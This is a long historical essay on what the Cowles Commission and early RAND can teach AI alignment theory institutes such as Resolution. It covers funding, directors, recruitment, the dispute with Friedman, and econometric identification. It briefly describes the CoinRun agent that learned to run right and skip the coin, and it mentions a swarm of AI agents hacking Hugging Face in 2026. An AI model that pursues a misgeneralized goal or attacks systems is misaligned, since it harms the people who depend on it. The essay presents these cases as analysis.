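# What the Cowles Commission and early RAND can teach institutes for AI alignment theory

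## The institutes compared and the theory alignment researchers want

Between the 1930s and about 1960, two American research institutes, the Cowles Commission for Research in Economics and the RAND Corporation, produced or sponsored much of modern econometrics, game theory, linear programming and decision theory. Econometrics uses statistical theory to estimate and test economic relations, and game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Since 2000 a handful of nonprofits have tried to do something comparable for artificial intelligence by working out, in general terms, when an AI system will do what people want. Cowles and RAND are a natural place for them to look for lessons because both put mathematicians to work, outside the ordinary university departments, on practical subjects that most practitioners handled without much mathematics, and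 both got results that people still use.

### The institutes

Alfred Cowles, an investment adviser, founded the Cowles Commission in Colorado Springs in 1932. It moved to the University of Chicago in 1939 and to Yale in 1955, where it became the Cowles Foundation; this report calls both "Cowles". Its stated purpose was to advance economic theory "in its relation to mathematics and statistics", and it was small. *The Cowles Commission at the University of Chicago, 1939–1955* (Dimand 2022) records that it had four rent-free rooms in Chicago and a guarantee from its founder of at least $12,000 a year (less than $300,000 at today's prices), which had to pay for a journal as well as the research. Even in Chicago, according to *Trygve Haavelmo at the Cowles Commission* (Bjerkholt 2013), the institute's own money covered only basic activities and some of the salaries, and several research associates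 were part-timers with teaching posts. *The Cowles Commission and the Emerging Chicago School* (Dimand and Rivot 2020) lists nine people who held Cowles posts in the Chicago years and later won the Nobel prize in economics.

The US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in 1946 under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, and it became an independent nonprofit in 1948. According to RAND's *Our History*, its purpose was to keep the civilian scientists who had helped win the war. RAND was a contract research organization far bigger than Cowles, which consisted almost entirely of theorists. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, counts more than two hundred professionals in under two years, and Time's *Top Hand at Rand* gives a staff of nearly 1,200 some twenty years after the start. Most of them did not do theory. They studied subjects such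 as satellites, titanium and the damage from nuclear bombs. RAND's leaders brought in mathematicians because they hoped to build a "science of warfare".

An independent alignment institute is a research organization, usually a nonprofit, working on AI alignment outside university departments and the companies building the most capable models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000, the Alignment Research Center in 2021 and Resolution in 2026. At its launch, Resolution aimed for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, which would put it between Cowles and early RAND in size. Its purpose is to find, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, grounds for confidence that the system will behave well. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant from one philanthropic funder, with $108 million given outright and $52 million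 that depends on hiring and computing needs.

Not every such institute is a theory institute. Redwood Research, for example, is better known for experiments. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Redwood as one of two outfits that OpenAI called in after a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for software developers, in July 2026. Coefficient Giving finances Redwood too, so "independent" here means independent of the AI companies and the universities, but not necessarily of a patron.

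### Alignment, and why testing may not be enough

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Most of the difficulty is in making them do so reliably. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and score what it does. An algorithm then changes the values to raise the scores. The resulting system scores well in the training situations, but there is usually more than one way to do that.

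Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a simple example in 2022. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned its reward only by getting the coin, which was always at the far right end of the training levels. After the agent had become very good at this, the researchers moved the coin. The agent still cleared obstacles as skilfully as before, but it mostly ran past the coin to the right end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward during training, so the developers could not have told from the agent's scores which of the two it had learned.

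The developers can easily fix this case by moving the coin in some of the training levels, but only if someone thinks to vary its position.

Testing does give information about how often a model will fail. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of the situations it meets in use, and its *n* tests are a random sample of those situations. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5 percent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, then, a developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the model fails in fewer than about three uses in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the use. The CoinRun agent could have passed a million levels of the training kind, and the formula would have given a tiny failure rate that had no bearing on a level with the coin in the middle.

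Resolution worries about this gap. Developers observe alignment in situations they control, such as training and evaluations, but need it to hold in situations they cannot easily control, such as long tasks in the world. Alignment theory is mathematical or conceptual work to find general reasons why an AI system will or will not be aligned, beyond testing particular models. If someone had good reason to think that a training method produces agents that seek the coin and never agents that go right, they would not need to imagine every place the coin could be.

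Resolution's researchers have two kinds of such reason in mind. One is a better science of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. With a full enough account of how the data and the training algorithm shape a network, a developer could rule out some outcomes beforehand. The other is an asymptotic guarantee, a theorem that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerably low level if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Theorists have such guarantees for some reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and reward, but not for neural networks. Rather than prove one for neural networks, Resolution plans to prove theorems that assume certain things about training, and then to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible.

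However, a theorem whose assumptions only nearly hold for a system does not strictly apply to it, and "large enough" may be larger than is practical. Resolution concedes much of this. It describes its own theories and proofs as "toy", grants that an experiment could always add confidence to a proof, and knows of no single line of attack that is highly likely to work. It also says that no theory nonprofit has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. But it calls most of the AI companies' methods reactive, meaning that they work but give little insight into when they will fail. (Resolution was recruiting when it wrote this, and researchers inside the companies would no doubt describe their work differently.) The remaining case for theory is fairly modest. Theory and experiment tend to miss different mistakes, so a wrong idea is less likely to get past both.

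### Three tests of lasting theory

Plenty of theory is correct but has little influence, so it helps to define success before comparing work from 1950 with work from 2026. Here, a theory is lasting if it passes three tests. The first is uptake, meaning that people other than the originators and their close colleagues build on it. The second is transfer, meaning that it survives outside its first application. The third is a change in practice, meaning that someone whose job is not research does something differently because of it.

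Prizes are not among the tests, because a prize in economics mostly reflects what other economists value. Dimand notes that a future Nobel laureate wrote or edited seven of the eight monographs Cowles published in the 1950s. That record is evidence of uptake, but only weak evidence of anything else.

Linear programming passes all three. It is a method for finding the best plan when both the goal and the limits are weighted sums of the quantities to choose. For example, it can find how many flights of each type to schedule to deliver the most cargo with a given stock of crews and fuel. According to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, a history from the professional society for operations research, George Dantzig and others on the Air Force's Project SCOOP in the Pentagon developed its basic features between 1947 and 1952, including the simplex method for computing an answer.

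Researchers took up linear programming quickly. Ralph Gomory devised algorithms for problems whose answers must be whole numbers, and Dantzig and others extended the method to quadratic objectives and uncertain quantities. A group of Princeton mathematicians worked on the equivalence between linear programs and two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists already knew that such games have solutions, and Dimand explains that they now had a way to find them. By 1951 the subject had its own conference series. A society later grew out of it, and Düppe and Weintraub (2013) write in *Siting the New Economic Science* that economists hardly knew its founders.

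The method just as clearly transferred to other problems. It began with Air Force planning, and by 1949 Tjalling Koopmans, the research director of Cowles, was using it to rebuild the economic theory of production. He saw that economists could treat a whole economy as an enormous linear program, with market prices corresponding to the values that Dantzig's mathematics assigns to scarce resources. Researchers at RAND meanwhile applied the method to factory production and to finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities.

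INFORMS gives two examples of practical use. A linear programming package for RAND's own computer stayed in use for ten years. The more telling example is from New York, where the fire department faced a rising number of alarms from 1968, and adding men and engines did not help much. Two researchers at RAND's New York institute used mathematical programming, the wider family of methods that grew out of linear programming, to decide which idle fire companies should move into firehouses whose own crews were out at a fire. The institute's work as a whole changed how the department deployed its men and equipment, so linear programming deserves some indirect credit for the change.

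A theory can be taken up without doing well on the other tests. Activity analysis, the theory of production that Koopmans built on linear programming, was important when economists reconstructed their general theory of markets, but Düppe and Weintraub find that it did not last as a theory in its own right. A lasting result can also have more than one institute behind it, and an institute may do as much for a theory by adopting it as by inventing it. Dantzig's group worked on linear programming in the Pentagon. Cowles, under a contract with RAND, organized the 1949 conference that brought economists and programmers together, and Dantzig moved to RAND only in 1952.

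### Limits of the comparison

Choosing Cowles and RAND because they succeeded seriously weakens this comparison. If ten institutes in 1950 had all had brilliant mathematicians and a patient patron, but only two had flourished, anyone who studied just those two might well credit the mathematicians and the patron, although eight institutes with the same advantages had come to little. To learn whether a feature helps, one has to compare how institutes fared with and without it, which is impossible with only two successful institutes.

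RAND's imitators, including the Mitre Corporation and the Institute for Defense Analyses, provide some evidence about the missing cases. Hounshell judges that none of them matched RAND in producing new knowledge. He attributes RAND's record to the timing and circumstances of its creation as well as to its habit of independent research. If he is right, copying RAND's organizational form was not enough to match its record even in the 1950s, during the Cold War and with military funding still available.

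Memory makes the selection problem worse, because much of what historians know about Cowles comes from participants looking back decades later, after they had become famous. Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu both remembered the 1949 conference as a turning point. Düppe and Weintraub argue that nobody there could have recognized it as one at the time, and note that Koopmans had sent the invitations only a month ahead.

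Comparisons within a single institute are somewhat safer. Cowles had the same patron and much the same purpose in Colorado as in Chicago, but Bjerkholt finds that it published rather little research before the move. Its later success is therefore more likely to have come from something that changed than from its patron or purpose. For the same reason, the projects that failed at Cowles and RAND deserve as close a look as those that worked.

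An Air Force planner could say what made one plan better than another, and the rest was mathematics, but alignment researchers have no agreed mathematical statement of what it means for a system to do as people intend. RAND met a similar problem when it tried to apply its tools to whole wars. Its analysts repeatedly ran into what they called the "specification problem", which Hounshell describes as uncertainty over what they were optimizing and what they ought to be optimizing. Alignment may resemble this troubled part of RAND's work more than it resembles linear programming, in which case the famous successes are the wrong place to look for lessons.

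Some of the conditions were also peculiar to the time, and no institute can arrange for them. Takami (2019), in *The Role of the Cowles Commission and RAND Corporation*, observes that the Great Depression turned scientists such as Koopmans towards economics and prompted Alfred Cowles to give his money, and that the Second World War drove many European mathematical economists to the United States.

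Finally, alignment researchers believe they face a deadline. Resolution thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might arrive in the next few years. At its launch it wrote that it had perhaps two or three years to affect how companies build AI, and that institutes which share ideas every six months would get very few rounds of exchange in that time. Cowles was eleven years old when its most productive period began, and the New York fire studies came about twenty years after the simplex method. Advice to be patient, even if it is good, doesn't help people who expect to have so little time. RAND had urgent work too. Its first assignment, the design of a satellite, came with a three-week deadline, and many of its researchers thought they were saving the human race. But the satellite design was an engineering study, and there was no date after which game theory would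 have come too late.

Resolution hopes to meet the deadline by having AI systems do much of the research. It cites the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, as a sign that they can now do serious mathematics. If they can do years of theoretical work in months, the pace of research in the 1950s is a poor guide to the pace now. Resolution is not confident that this will work in time. Someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving and which definitions to start from, and Resolution judged at its launch that the models did this less well than the best human researchers. The experience of the older institutes might carry over at least to this choice of problems.

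## The Cowles Commission from 1932 to 1955

### A patron and a learned society

Alfred Cowles wanted to know whether anyone could forecast share prices. After the crash of 1929, he gave up his own forecasting service and began to test other forecasters. According to Kapuria-Foreman's *The Cowles Commission*, he compared the advice that 24 financial publications gave between January 1928 and June 1932 with what chance would have produced. The best forecaster did only slightly better than chance, and the worst did much worse.

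In the summer of 1931 Cowles discussed his figures with the head of a tuberculosis laboratory, who referred him to Harold Davis, a professor of mathematics. Cowles asked Davis whether one could compute a correlation involving 24 variables. Davis recommended punched-card machines. He also suggested that Cowles contact the Econometric Society, which a group of economists and statisticians had started the year before, and perhaps pay for a journal.

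Cowles met the society's president, Irving Fisher, that October. In a letter written in Fisher's office and quoted by Bjerkholt, he offered to set up a research foundation guided "very largely in its research policy" by the society's advice, and to cover any deficit of the journal. The European members were less keen than Fisher and rejected the name Econometric Foundation, but they voted to accept the offer. The society chose an advisory council of five, including Fisher and the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. INFORMS's *Cowles Foundation (Yale/Chicago)* dates the commission's Colorado charter to 9 September 1932.

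Cowles, a businessman, had agreed to let a society of scholars tell him what to study, but for five years this made little difference. He and his small staff compiled indexes of share prices, and individual members followed their own interests, among them silver money and the effect of climate on tuberculosis. Then Frisch, who spent much of the summer of 1937 in Colorado Springs, wrote Cowles a nine-page memorandum. He pointed out that the share price work was the commission's only large project, and he proposed a second on "economic control", by which he meant working out the direct and indirect effects of a particular government measure on a whole economy. This would require a system of equations, each describing a relation that stays the same even when the others change. Frisch thought the commission should settle on a program of this kind first and then look for a director to suit it.

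Cowles could not act on this at once. His first research director had left in January 1937, and Davis, who filled in, left in August. Early in 1938 Cowles sounded out Jacob Marschak, the director of Oxford's Institute of Statistics, about the job at a salary of $8,000, but withdrew the offer by telegram because the Rockefeller Foundation had turned down his request for money. Bjerkholt argues that historians have largely missed Frisch's influence on Cowles in these years. The memorandum describes fairly well what the commission did after 1943, but few if any of the people who chose the director for that period had read it. Frisch's ideas seem to have reached the commission mostly through his former student Trygve Haavelmo.

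### The Colorado conferences

The commission's most important activity in Colorado was its annual summer conference, held from 1935 to 1940. It took up most of July. Participants lived in the dormitories of Colorado College and had plenty of time for hikes and picnics between papers on significance tests, curve fitting and probability. The guests included the statistician R. A. Fisher and the economist Joseph Schumpeter, and by 1939 there were more than a hundred visitors. Cowles also used the conferences to assess possible directors. He offered Marschak $400 towards the cost of coming in 1937.

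Haavelmo arrived for the 1939 conference at 27, with enough money for about nine months in the United States. He already knew Marschak, who had come over from Oxford on a fellowship, but had never met Abraham Wald, a mathematician who had left Vienna after the German annexation and now taught at Columbia University. Haavelmo wrote to Frisch that these two were the best people there. The three stayed on after the conference with a few others for an informal colloquium on statistical testing and estimation, the subject Haavelmo had come to work on.

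They kept this up for two years. Haavelmo attended Wald's lectures in New York in the spring of 1940, and both went to the last Colorado conference that summer, mainly to spend time together. In June 1941 Haavelmo persuaded Wald to join him for a month in the Maine woods, where Wald helped with the mathematics of some difficult sections of Haavelmo's essay on why economists should treat their relations as probabilistic. Haavelmo finished the essay that year and distributed perhaps fewer than a hundred copies.

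None of the three was working at the commission then. Wald had held one of its fellowships, worth $1,000 a year, but had left for Columbia after a few months. Cowles provided a place to meet and four weeks with little else to do. The rest depended on outside funding and some luck. In November 1939 Haavelmo told Frisch that he had more or less given up hope of a Rockefeller fellowship, and two days later he heard that he had one. Without it he would have been back in Norway before the German invasion, and Bjerkholt doubts that he would then have had a place in the history of econometrics.

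### Chicago and the choice of a director

Kapuria-Foreman reports three explanations for the move to Chicago: nobody suitable would come to Colorado Springs as director, Colorado had changed its tax laws, and the death of Cowles's father in January 1939 left Cowles with family businesses to look after in Chicago. All three could be true, and the death probably determined the timing. On 6 February Cowles met the president of the University of Chicago, Robert Hutchins, and offered him a commission with nine staff and an income of $27,000 a year (a little over $600,000 at today's prices). The university would provide offices and pay about half the salaries of the director and two research associates, who would teach part-time in return. Its trustees agreed within a week. A vice-president calculated that the university would gain six units of teaching and save $2,652.

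Hutchins suggested starting with someone local, Theodore Yntema of the business school, partly because he feared the economics department would otherwise ask for "a big man" from abroad. Yntema resigned in September 1942, after the Commission had lost most of its staff to the war. The chairman of the economics department warned that the university might soon have a "white elephant" on its hands.

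The university collected 28 names for the succession, and Hutchins and three colleagues cut them to four in one meeting. They then asked two economists for advice. Alvin Hansen of Harvard slightly preferred his colleague Gottfried Haberler. Oskar Lange, a research associate of the commission who was on leave in New York, wrote strongly in favour of Marschak. Lange thought that Haberler would turn the commission towards general economic research, and that Arthur Burns would make it a smaller version of his employer, the National Bureau of Economic Research, which specialized in collecting and describing economic data. He thought only Marschak knew the mathematical statistics needed for the work the founders had intended.

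Bjerkholt thinks this letter more or less decided the matter, although Cowles also wanted Marschak. If Lange was right, the university was choosing a research program when it chose a director, even though the rest of the discussion was about which person to appoint. The patron, the offices and the host would have been the same under any of the four candidates.

### How Marschak found people

Marschak started in January 1943 with almost no staff. In June he told Wald that good econometric work needed an economic theorist, a mathematician, someone who could find and judge the data, and someone to manage the computing. He wanted Wald as the mathematician and spent two and a half years trying to recruit him.

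Marschak first offered Wald a research post at $3,500 in September 1943. Wald declined by telegram because it came without a place on the faculty. Marschak then persuaded two departments to create an associate professorship. Wald decided to accept it on the train home from his visit, but then learned that Columbia was about to promote him. In the spring of 1945 Chicago offered him a full professorship at $8,000, which Columbia matched. Marschak's hopes revived that autumn, when the statistician Harold Hotelling, to whom Wald felt indebted, was about to leave Columbia. But Columbia improved its terms again and Wald stayed.

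Wald may have been bargaining, or he may just have found it hard to decide. The commission never managed to hire him, but he still helped it a great deal. Marschak timed a January 1945 conference on statistical inference to suit Wald, and thought him as productive there as all the other guests together. Wald also gave frank opinions of other statisticians whenever Marschak asked. Wald mentioned that Theodore Anderson, a young statistician, needed something to do for half a year. Marschak met Anderson two weeks later and hired him.

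Haavelmo was unavailable for a different reason. From 1942 he worked for the Norwegian government in exile, first on shipping and then at its embassy in Washington. Marschak made him a research associate in July 1943, but only so that the commission could publish his essay in a series closed to outsiders. Wartime paper rationing prevented this, and the essay came out in 1944 as an issue of the society's journal, *Econometrica*. Haavelmo came to Chicago for a year in January 1946. Theodore Schultz, an agricultural economist in the economics department, paid his $4,000 salary from a project on the demand for farm products. Bjerkholt believes Haavelmo was the only research associate who never received money from Cowles.

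Tjalling Koopmans, a Dutch economist doing statistical work for a wartime shipping board in Washington, wrote in August 1943 to ask whether Chicago might have a place for him. Marschak offered $2,500 a year and hoped to add part of a Rockefeller grant. Leonid Hurwicz, who had come from Europe in 1940, was already attached to the commission. When he took a post in Iowa, Marschak arranged for him to keep reading drafts and attending meetings, and a Guggenheim fellowship later brought him back for a year. Lawrence Klein had just finished his doctorate under Paul Samuelson at MIT when Marschak, over dinner at a conference, offered him two years' salary, with a third year if Klein could win a fellowship elsewhere. Herman Rubin was a 17-year-old mathematics student, and Marschak wrote to his draft board asking to keep him until the January 1945 conference was over.

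Düppe and Weintraub stress that the commission recruited from among European refugees rather than from the Chicago faculty. American universities were often closed to Jewish scholars in those years, so an institute with little money could find extremely good people who had few other offers. Chicago's mathematics department had passed up Wald in 1939, when hiring him would have cost $1,000. By 1945 Columbia wanted to keep him, and Cowles failed to recruit him.

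### Staff meetings and discussion papers

The core team in February 1946 had eight members: Marschak, Koopmans, Haavelmo, Hurwicz, Klein, Anderson, Rubin and another young mathematician, Roy Leipnik. They normally met twice a week to discuss one or two papers, seldom with more than ten people present, and somebody took minutes. During the opening presentation the others could interrupt only with clarifying questions. People later called this the Cowles Commission Rule, but Marschak traced it to the Econometric Society's early meetings in Europe. The commission also held seminars, where the papers were closer to publication and the speaker might come from outside.

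The work could go quickly. On 24 December 1945 Abraham Girshick, a statistician at the Department of Agriculture, wrote to Marschak with a new way of estimating a small system of equations. By 10 January Koopmans and Rubin had written a two-page note on why it worked, and the staff discussed it on the 18th. Anderson and Rubin then wrote a ten-page generalization, which the whole team went through at two meetings in February. The minutes went to Girshick and Wald. In April Anderson presented the method in Washington. The meetings only partly explain this speed, since Anderson had already worked out the necessary algebra for his dissertation.

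Publication was much slower. The paper on this method appeared in 1949, and the book from the January 1945 conference in 1950. In the meantime the staff circulated drafts, later as numbered discussion papers. These could be anything from criticism of a colleague's work to a nearly complete article. Dimand and Rivot cite two that Carl Christ wrote in 1949. Number 241 contains his comments on the second draft of Klein's book about the American economy. Number 269 is a draft of his own article, which he took to a conference that November. He published a revised version in 1951, which the commission then reissued in a separate numbered series for finished papers.

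### Money and the university

The commission depended on annual gifts, mostly from Cowles's relatives, and the university would not absorb it without some assurance about the future. In October 1944 a dean reported Marschak's fear that Cowles was in poor health and might die at any time. Cowles replied that he would not bind himself legally but expected contributions of $20,000 a year for the next five years, at least half of which would go to Marschak's statistical program. Marschak proposed to ask the Rockefeller Foundation for another $10,000 a year. He had to apply through a university committee because the social science dean had decided in 1940 that the commission should not approach the foundation by itself.

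In 1947 Cowles raised the commitment to $25,000. Consumer prices had risen about 60 percent since 1939, so this was worth much less than the income he had brought to Chicago. A proposal for an endowment that would earn $50,000 a year came to nothing at the time.

Marschak complained that short contracts made it hard to keep experienced people, and that the commission was wasting money training apprentices who soon left. He also had to defend his freedom to hire. In December 1945 he told the university's president that a department looks for good teachers across a whole field, while a research group needs specialists, some from other disciplines. He said the research would stop if he had to wait for economists to approve every mathematician. He thought the size of the group was about right or slightly too small.

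Koopmans became research director in the summer of 1948, and in January 1949 he signed a contract with a new funder, RAND, for work on the theory of resource allocation. Düppe and Weintraub say that he was replacing support withdrawn by the Rockefeller Foundation and the Social Science Research Council. The withdrawal must have been partial or temporary, because Dimand and Rivot record a successful application to Rockefeller on the same subject.

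Historians disagree about how far the new money directed the research. Philip Mirowski has called RAND the main intellectual influence on Cowles in the 1950s. Düppe and Weintraub reply that several of the purest theorists at Cowles, including Gerard Debreu and Hurwicz, had no connection with RAND, and that RAND did not care what happened to economics as a discipline. Their reply seems fair for the abstract theory of markets. It is less convincing for the work on resource allocation, which was what RAND had paid for, though Koopmans had been interested in such problems since his years in shipping.

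### The quarrel with the Chicago economists

Milton Friedman joined the economics department in 1946 and became the commission's most persistent critic. His former teachers Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell had spent years at the National Bureau measuring business cycles, and in 1947 Koopmans attacked their book on the subject in a review called "Measurement Without Theory". The Cowles economists held that one could not learn from data how an economy would respond to a new policy without first writing down a theory of how its parts interacted. They also hoped governments would use the resulting models to stabilize employment and output.

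The Rockefeller Foundation asked Friedman for his opinion of the commission, and Dimand and Rivot quote his reply at length. He described two articles of faith at Cowles: that economists could already build a model of the whole economy good enough for prediction, and that the model should be a system of simultaneous equations. He believed neither, but he thought that nobody could yet refute them, that most experiments in a new field fail, and that this one deserved "a fair trial". He expected it to fail because nearly all the staff were mathematicians or statisticians who had never done careful quantitative work on a limited part of the economy. He also asked the commission to explain its work in language other economists could follow and to state in advance what results it would count as failure.

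Friedman attended the Cowles seminars, where he kept asking how to choose a model when many different ones were possible for the same period. Marschak once answered that more data would eventually reveal the true hypothesis, but that doesn't help a researcher decide when to give up. When Friedman also suggested that the estimates merely reflected the investigator's prejudices, Koopmans exclaimed, "But what if the investigator is honest?"

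Politics made things worse. Friedman thought that mathematicians tended to favour central planning because they expected every problem to have a clear-cut solution. Many of the Cowles economists were socialists or social democrats, and Klein joined the Communist Party while he was there. Koopmans, whose own views were well to the left, tried to keep politics out of the work. He objected strongly in 1946 when Klein proposed to build a model from Marx's economics, and he left two talks on the Soviet economy out of the published proceedings of the 1949 conference. Dimand and Rivot point out that free-market economists at Chicago later took up much the same mathematics, so the connection with planning that troubled Friedman was probably an accident of the period.

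The two sides could also respect each other. Friedman called Koopmans perhaps the ablest of the Cowles staff. In February 1946, Marschak had urged the university to hire both Friedman and Samuelson because he thought an argument between two sincere thinkers would be good for economics. The department made offers to both, but Samuelson turned it down twice. He later recalled that Cowles had left Chicago because it found the place hostile.

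### The move to Yale

The commission's time at Chicago ended over the choice of another director. Koopmans was due for a sabbatical, and the commission tried to recruit Kenneth Arrow, a former staff member who had gone to Stanford, but he declined. In 1953 it approached James Tobin of Yale, who would also have become a professor at Chicago. Tobin asked Schultz, by then chairman of economics, whether the department would have wanted him without the Cowles connection. Schultz said no, and Tobin declined as well.

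Clifford Hildreth, who was on the Cowles staff in those years and later wrote a history of the commission, attributed both refusals instead to the difficulty of raising a family in Chicago. Tobin could have had both reasons. Hildreth's is the only account of why Arrow refused, so his refusal may have had nothing to do with the quarrel with the department.

When Tobin telephoned to say no, Koopmans asked whether Yale might like to have him for his sabbatical. He spent 1954–55 there, while the two sides negotiated the transfer of the whole commission. Friedman wrote to Burns that the rumours were true, adding "Poor Yale". In his memoirs, Friedman attributed the move to Cowles's loyalty to Yale, where he had been a student, and to money that Chicago could not match. Dimand and Rivot reject this explanation. Cowles had refused an invitation from Yale in 1937, and in 1955 the requests for money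 came mainly from Yale. Yale insisted that Cowles provide an endowment, which Chicago had tried to get from him eight years earlier, and this is why the commission became a foundation. According to Tobin, Yale's economics department was not among the major ones in 1950. In a 1957 survey, department chairmen ranked it with Harvard's and Chicago's at the top among American universities, excluding specialized institutes such as MIT.

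## Econometrics at Cowles, 1941 to 1950, and its later tests

### Why a theory needs a probability model

Cowles's statistical work in Chicago grew out of Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), which he had drafted by 1941 with Wald's help. Economists at the time usually wrote down an exact relation, such as one between income and spending, fitted it to the data and then judged whether the fit was good. Many also reported standard errors, yet they refused to treat economic data as a draw from a probability distribution. Haavelmo argued that this was inconsistent, because a standard error describes how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another, which means nothing unless some chance process generates the samples.

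His main argument does not depend on standard errors, though. Suppose that, according to a theory, households spend exactly 80 percent of their income, and one year they spend 79.6 percent. Strictly, the theory is false. Most economists would call it close enough, but then they need a rule, fixed in advance, for how large a gap would count against the theory, and this rule is part of their claim. Widening the claim to "between 79 and 81 percent" does not solve the problem, because sooner or later some year will fall outside any band narrow enough to be interesting. An economist can instead defend the claim that large gaps are improbable. A theory in this form gives a probability to every possible set of data, and a researcher can reject it if the actual data belong to a set that is very unlikely under the theory.

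Other economists objected that probability applies to lotteries, where each draw is independent of the last, while this year's income depends on last year's. Haavelmo replied that one can treat a whole series of *n* observations as a single draw from a joint distribution of *n* variables, which need not be independent. He was right, but one can learn very little about a distribution from a single draw unless the theory already restricts its shape a great deal, so the conclusions depend heavily on those restrictions.

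Haavelmo also wanted to know which relations would last. Suppose someone drives a car on a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each position of the gas pedal. The record may be very accurate, and it is enough for driving on that road. But it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of friction hold whatever happens to the other parts. Borrowing a term from Frisch, Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the degree that it survives changes elsewhere in the system. He formally defined autonomy by how large a share of the structures an economy might plausibly have the relation holds in. Nobody can compute this share, and he described the search for autonomous relations as an art.

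The CoinRun agent's habit of going right had as little autonomy as the pedal record.

### Supply, demand and identification

Farm prices provide the simplest case of a relation that data can hide. Takami describes how Henry Moore and his pupil Henry Schultz brought least squares into American economics, where Schultz used it to estimate demand curves for farm products. Least squares picks the line that makes the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the observations as small as possible. To see what goes wrong, take a market with these two relations:

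demand: *q* = −*bp* + *u*

supply: *q* = *dp* + *v*

Here *q* is quantity and *p* is price, both measured from their averages, and *b* and *d* are positive. Everything else that moves demand is in *u*, everything else that moves supply is in *v*, and the two are uncorrelated. The market settles where demand equals supply, so −*bp* + *u* = *dp* + *v*, which gives

*p* = (*u* − *v*)/(*b* + *d*) and *q* = (*du* + *bv*)/(*b* + *d*).

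With plenty of data, a regression of *q* on *p* finds the slope cov(*p*, *q*)/var(*p*). Since *u* and *v* are uncorrelated, the covariance is (*d*·var(*u*) − *b*·var(*v*))/(*b* + *d*)² and the variance of *p* is (var(*u*) + var(*v*))/(*b* + *d*)². Dividing one by the other gives

slope = (*d*·var(*u*) − *b*·var(*v*))/(var(*u*) + var(*v*)).

This is a weighted average of the supply slope *d* and the demand slope −*b*. If demand hardly moves from year to year, shifts in supply trace out the demand curve, and the estimate is close to the demand slope. If supply hardly moves, the estimate is close to the supply slope. When *b* = *d* = 1 and the variances are equal, the estimate is zero. An economist would conclude that price and quantity are unrelated, even though a one-unit rise in price cuts demand by one unit and raises supply by one unit.

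A better statistical method would not help if it used the same data. Suppose var(*u*) and var(*v*) are both 1 in the first market. Then var(*p*) and var(*q*) are both 0.5, and the covariance of *p* and *q* is zero. A second market, with *b* = 2, *d* = 0.5, var(*u*) = 2.5 and var(*v*) = 0.625, gives the same three values. If the disturbances are normally distributed, no statistical test on prices and quantities can distinguish the two markets. But a tax of 1 per unit sold would raise the price to buyers by 0.5 in the first market and by 0.2 in the second.

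This is the problem of identification, which is whether any amount of data could uniquely determine a parameter, given the model's assumptions. The remedy is to know more about the market. Suppose that rainfall, *w*, affects the harvest but not the buyers, so supply is *q* = *dp* + *cw* + *v*, and that rainfall is uncorrelated with *u* and *v*. An extra unit of rain then changes the price by −*c*/(*b* + *d*) and the quantity by *bc*/(*b* + *d*). Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives −*b*, the demand slope. If wet years typically lower the price by 2 and raise the quantity by 2, then *b* is 1. This works because rain shifts the supply curve but, on average, not the demand curve, so the changes it causes in price and quantity trace out the demand curve.

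Economists now call *w* an instrumental variable. Philip Wright had published the method before the Chicago work, in an appendix to a 1928 book on tariffs. It works even if *u* and *v* are correlated with each other, but it requires that rain affects supply and that it affects the quantity demanded only through the price. If rain also keeps shoppers at home, the estimate is wrong, and an economist cannot detect the error from these figures. Rainfall alone does not identify the supply slope. For that, an economist needs something that shifts only demand, such as buyers' income, or must assume that *u* and *v* are uncorrelated.

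### The order condition and maximum likelihood

A model of a whole economy may have a dozen or more such equations, and the Cowles group worked out rules for checking them. Christ (1951), in *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, sets out the simplest, the order condition. It distinguishes jointly dependent variables, which the system determines together, such as price and quantity, from predetermined ones, such as rainfall or last year's income. The data can identify an equation with *H* jointly dependent variables only if the model has at least *H* − 1 predetermined variables that this equation leaves out. The demand equation above contains two jointly dependent variables and leaves out rainfall, so it passes. The supply equation leaves out nothing and fails. (The rule assumes no knowledge of how the disturbances are correlated.)

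Passing the count is necessary for identification but not sufficient. If rain had no effect on the harvest, the demand equation would still pass, but rainfall would be useless as an instrument. A stricter test, the rank condition, excludes such cases. An equation that leaves out more variables than it needs to is overidentified. Two instruments should then give the same slope apart from sampling error, and if the slopes clearly differ, at least one of the assumptions is false.

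The group preferred to estimate these equations by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The full-information version estimates all the equations together and uses every restriction in the model. The limited-information version estimates one equation at a time. It needs the complete form of that equation and data on all the model's predetermined variables, but not the form of the other equations. Roughly, it first regresses the jointly dependent variables on the predetermined ones and then works back to the equation. If the model is right, the estimates from both versions approach the true values as the sample grows. Full information is more precise in large samples, but it required so much computation that Christ knew of nobody who had used it on more than three equations without also assuming that the disturbances were independent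 of one another.

### Measurement without theory

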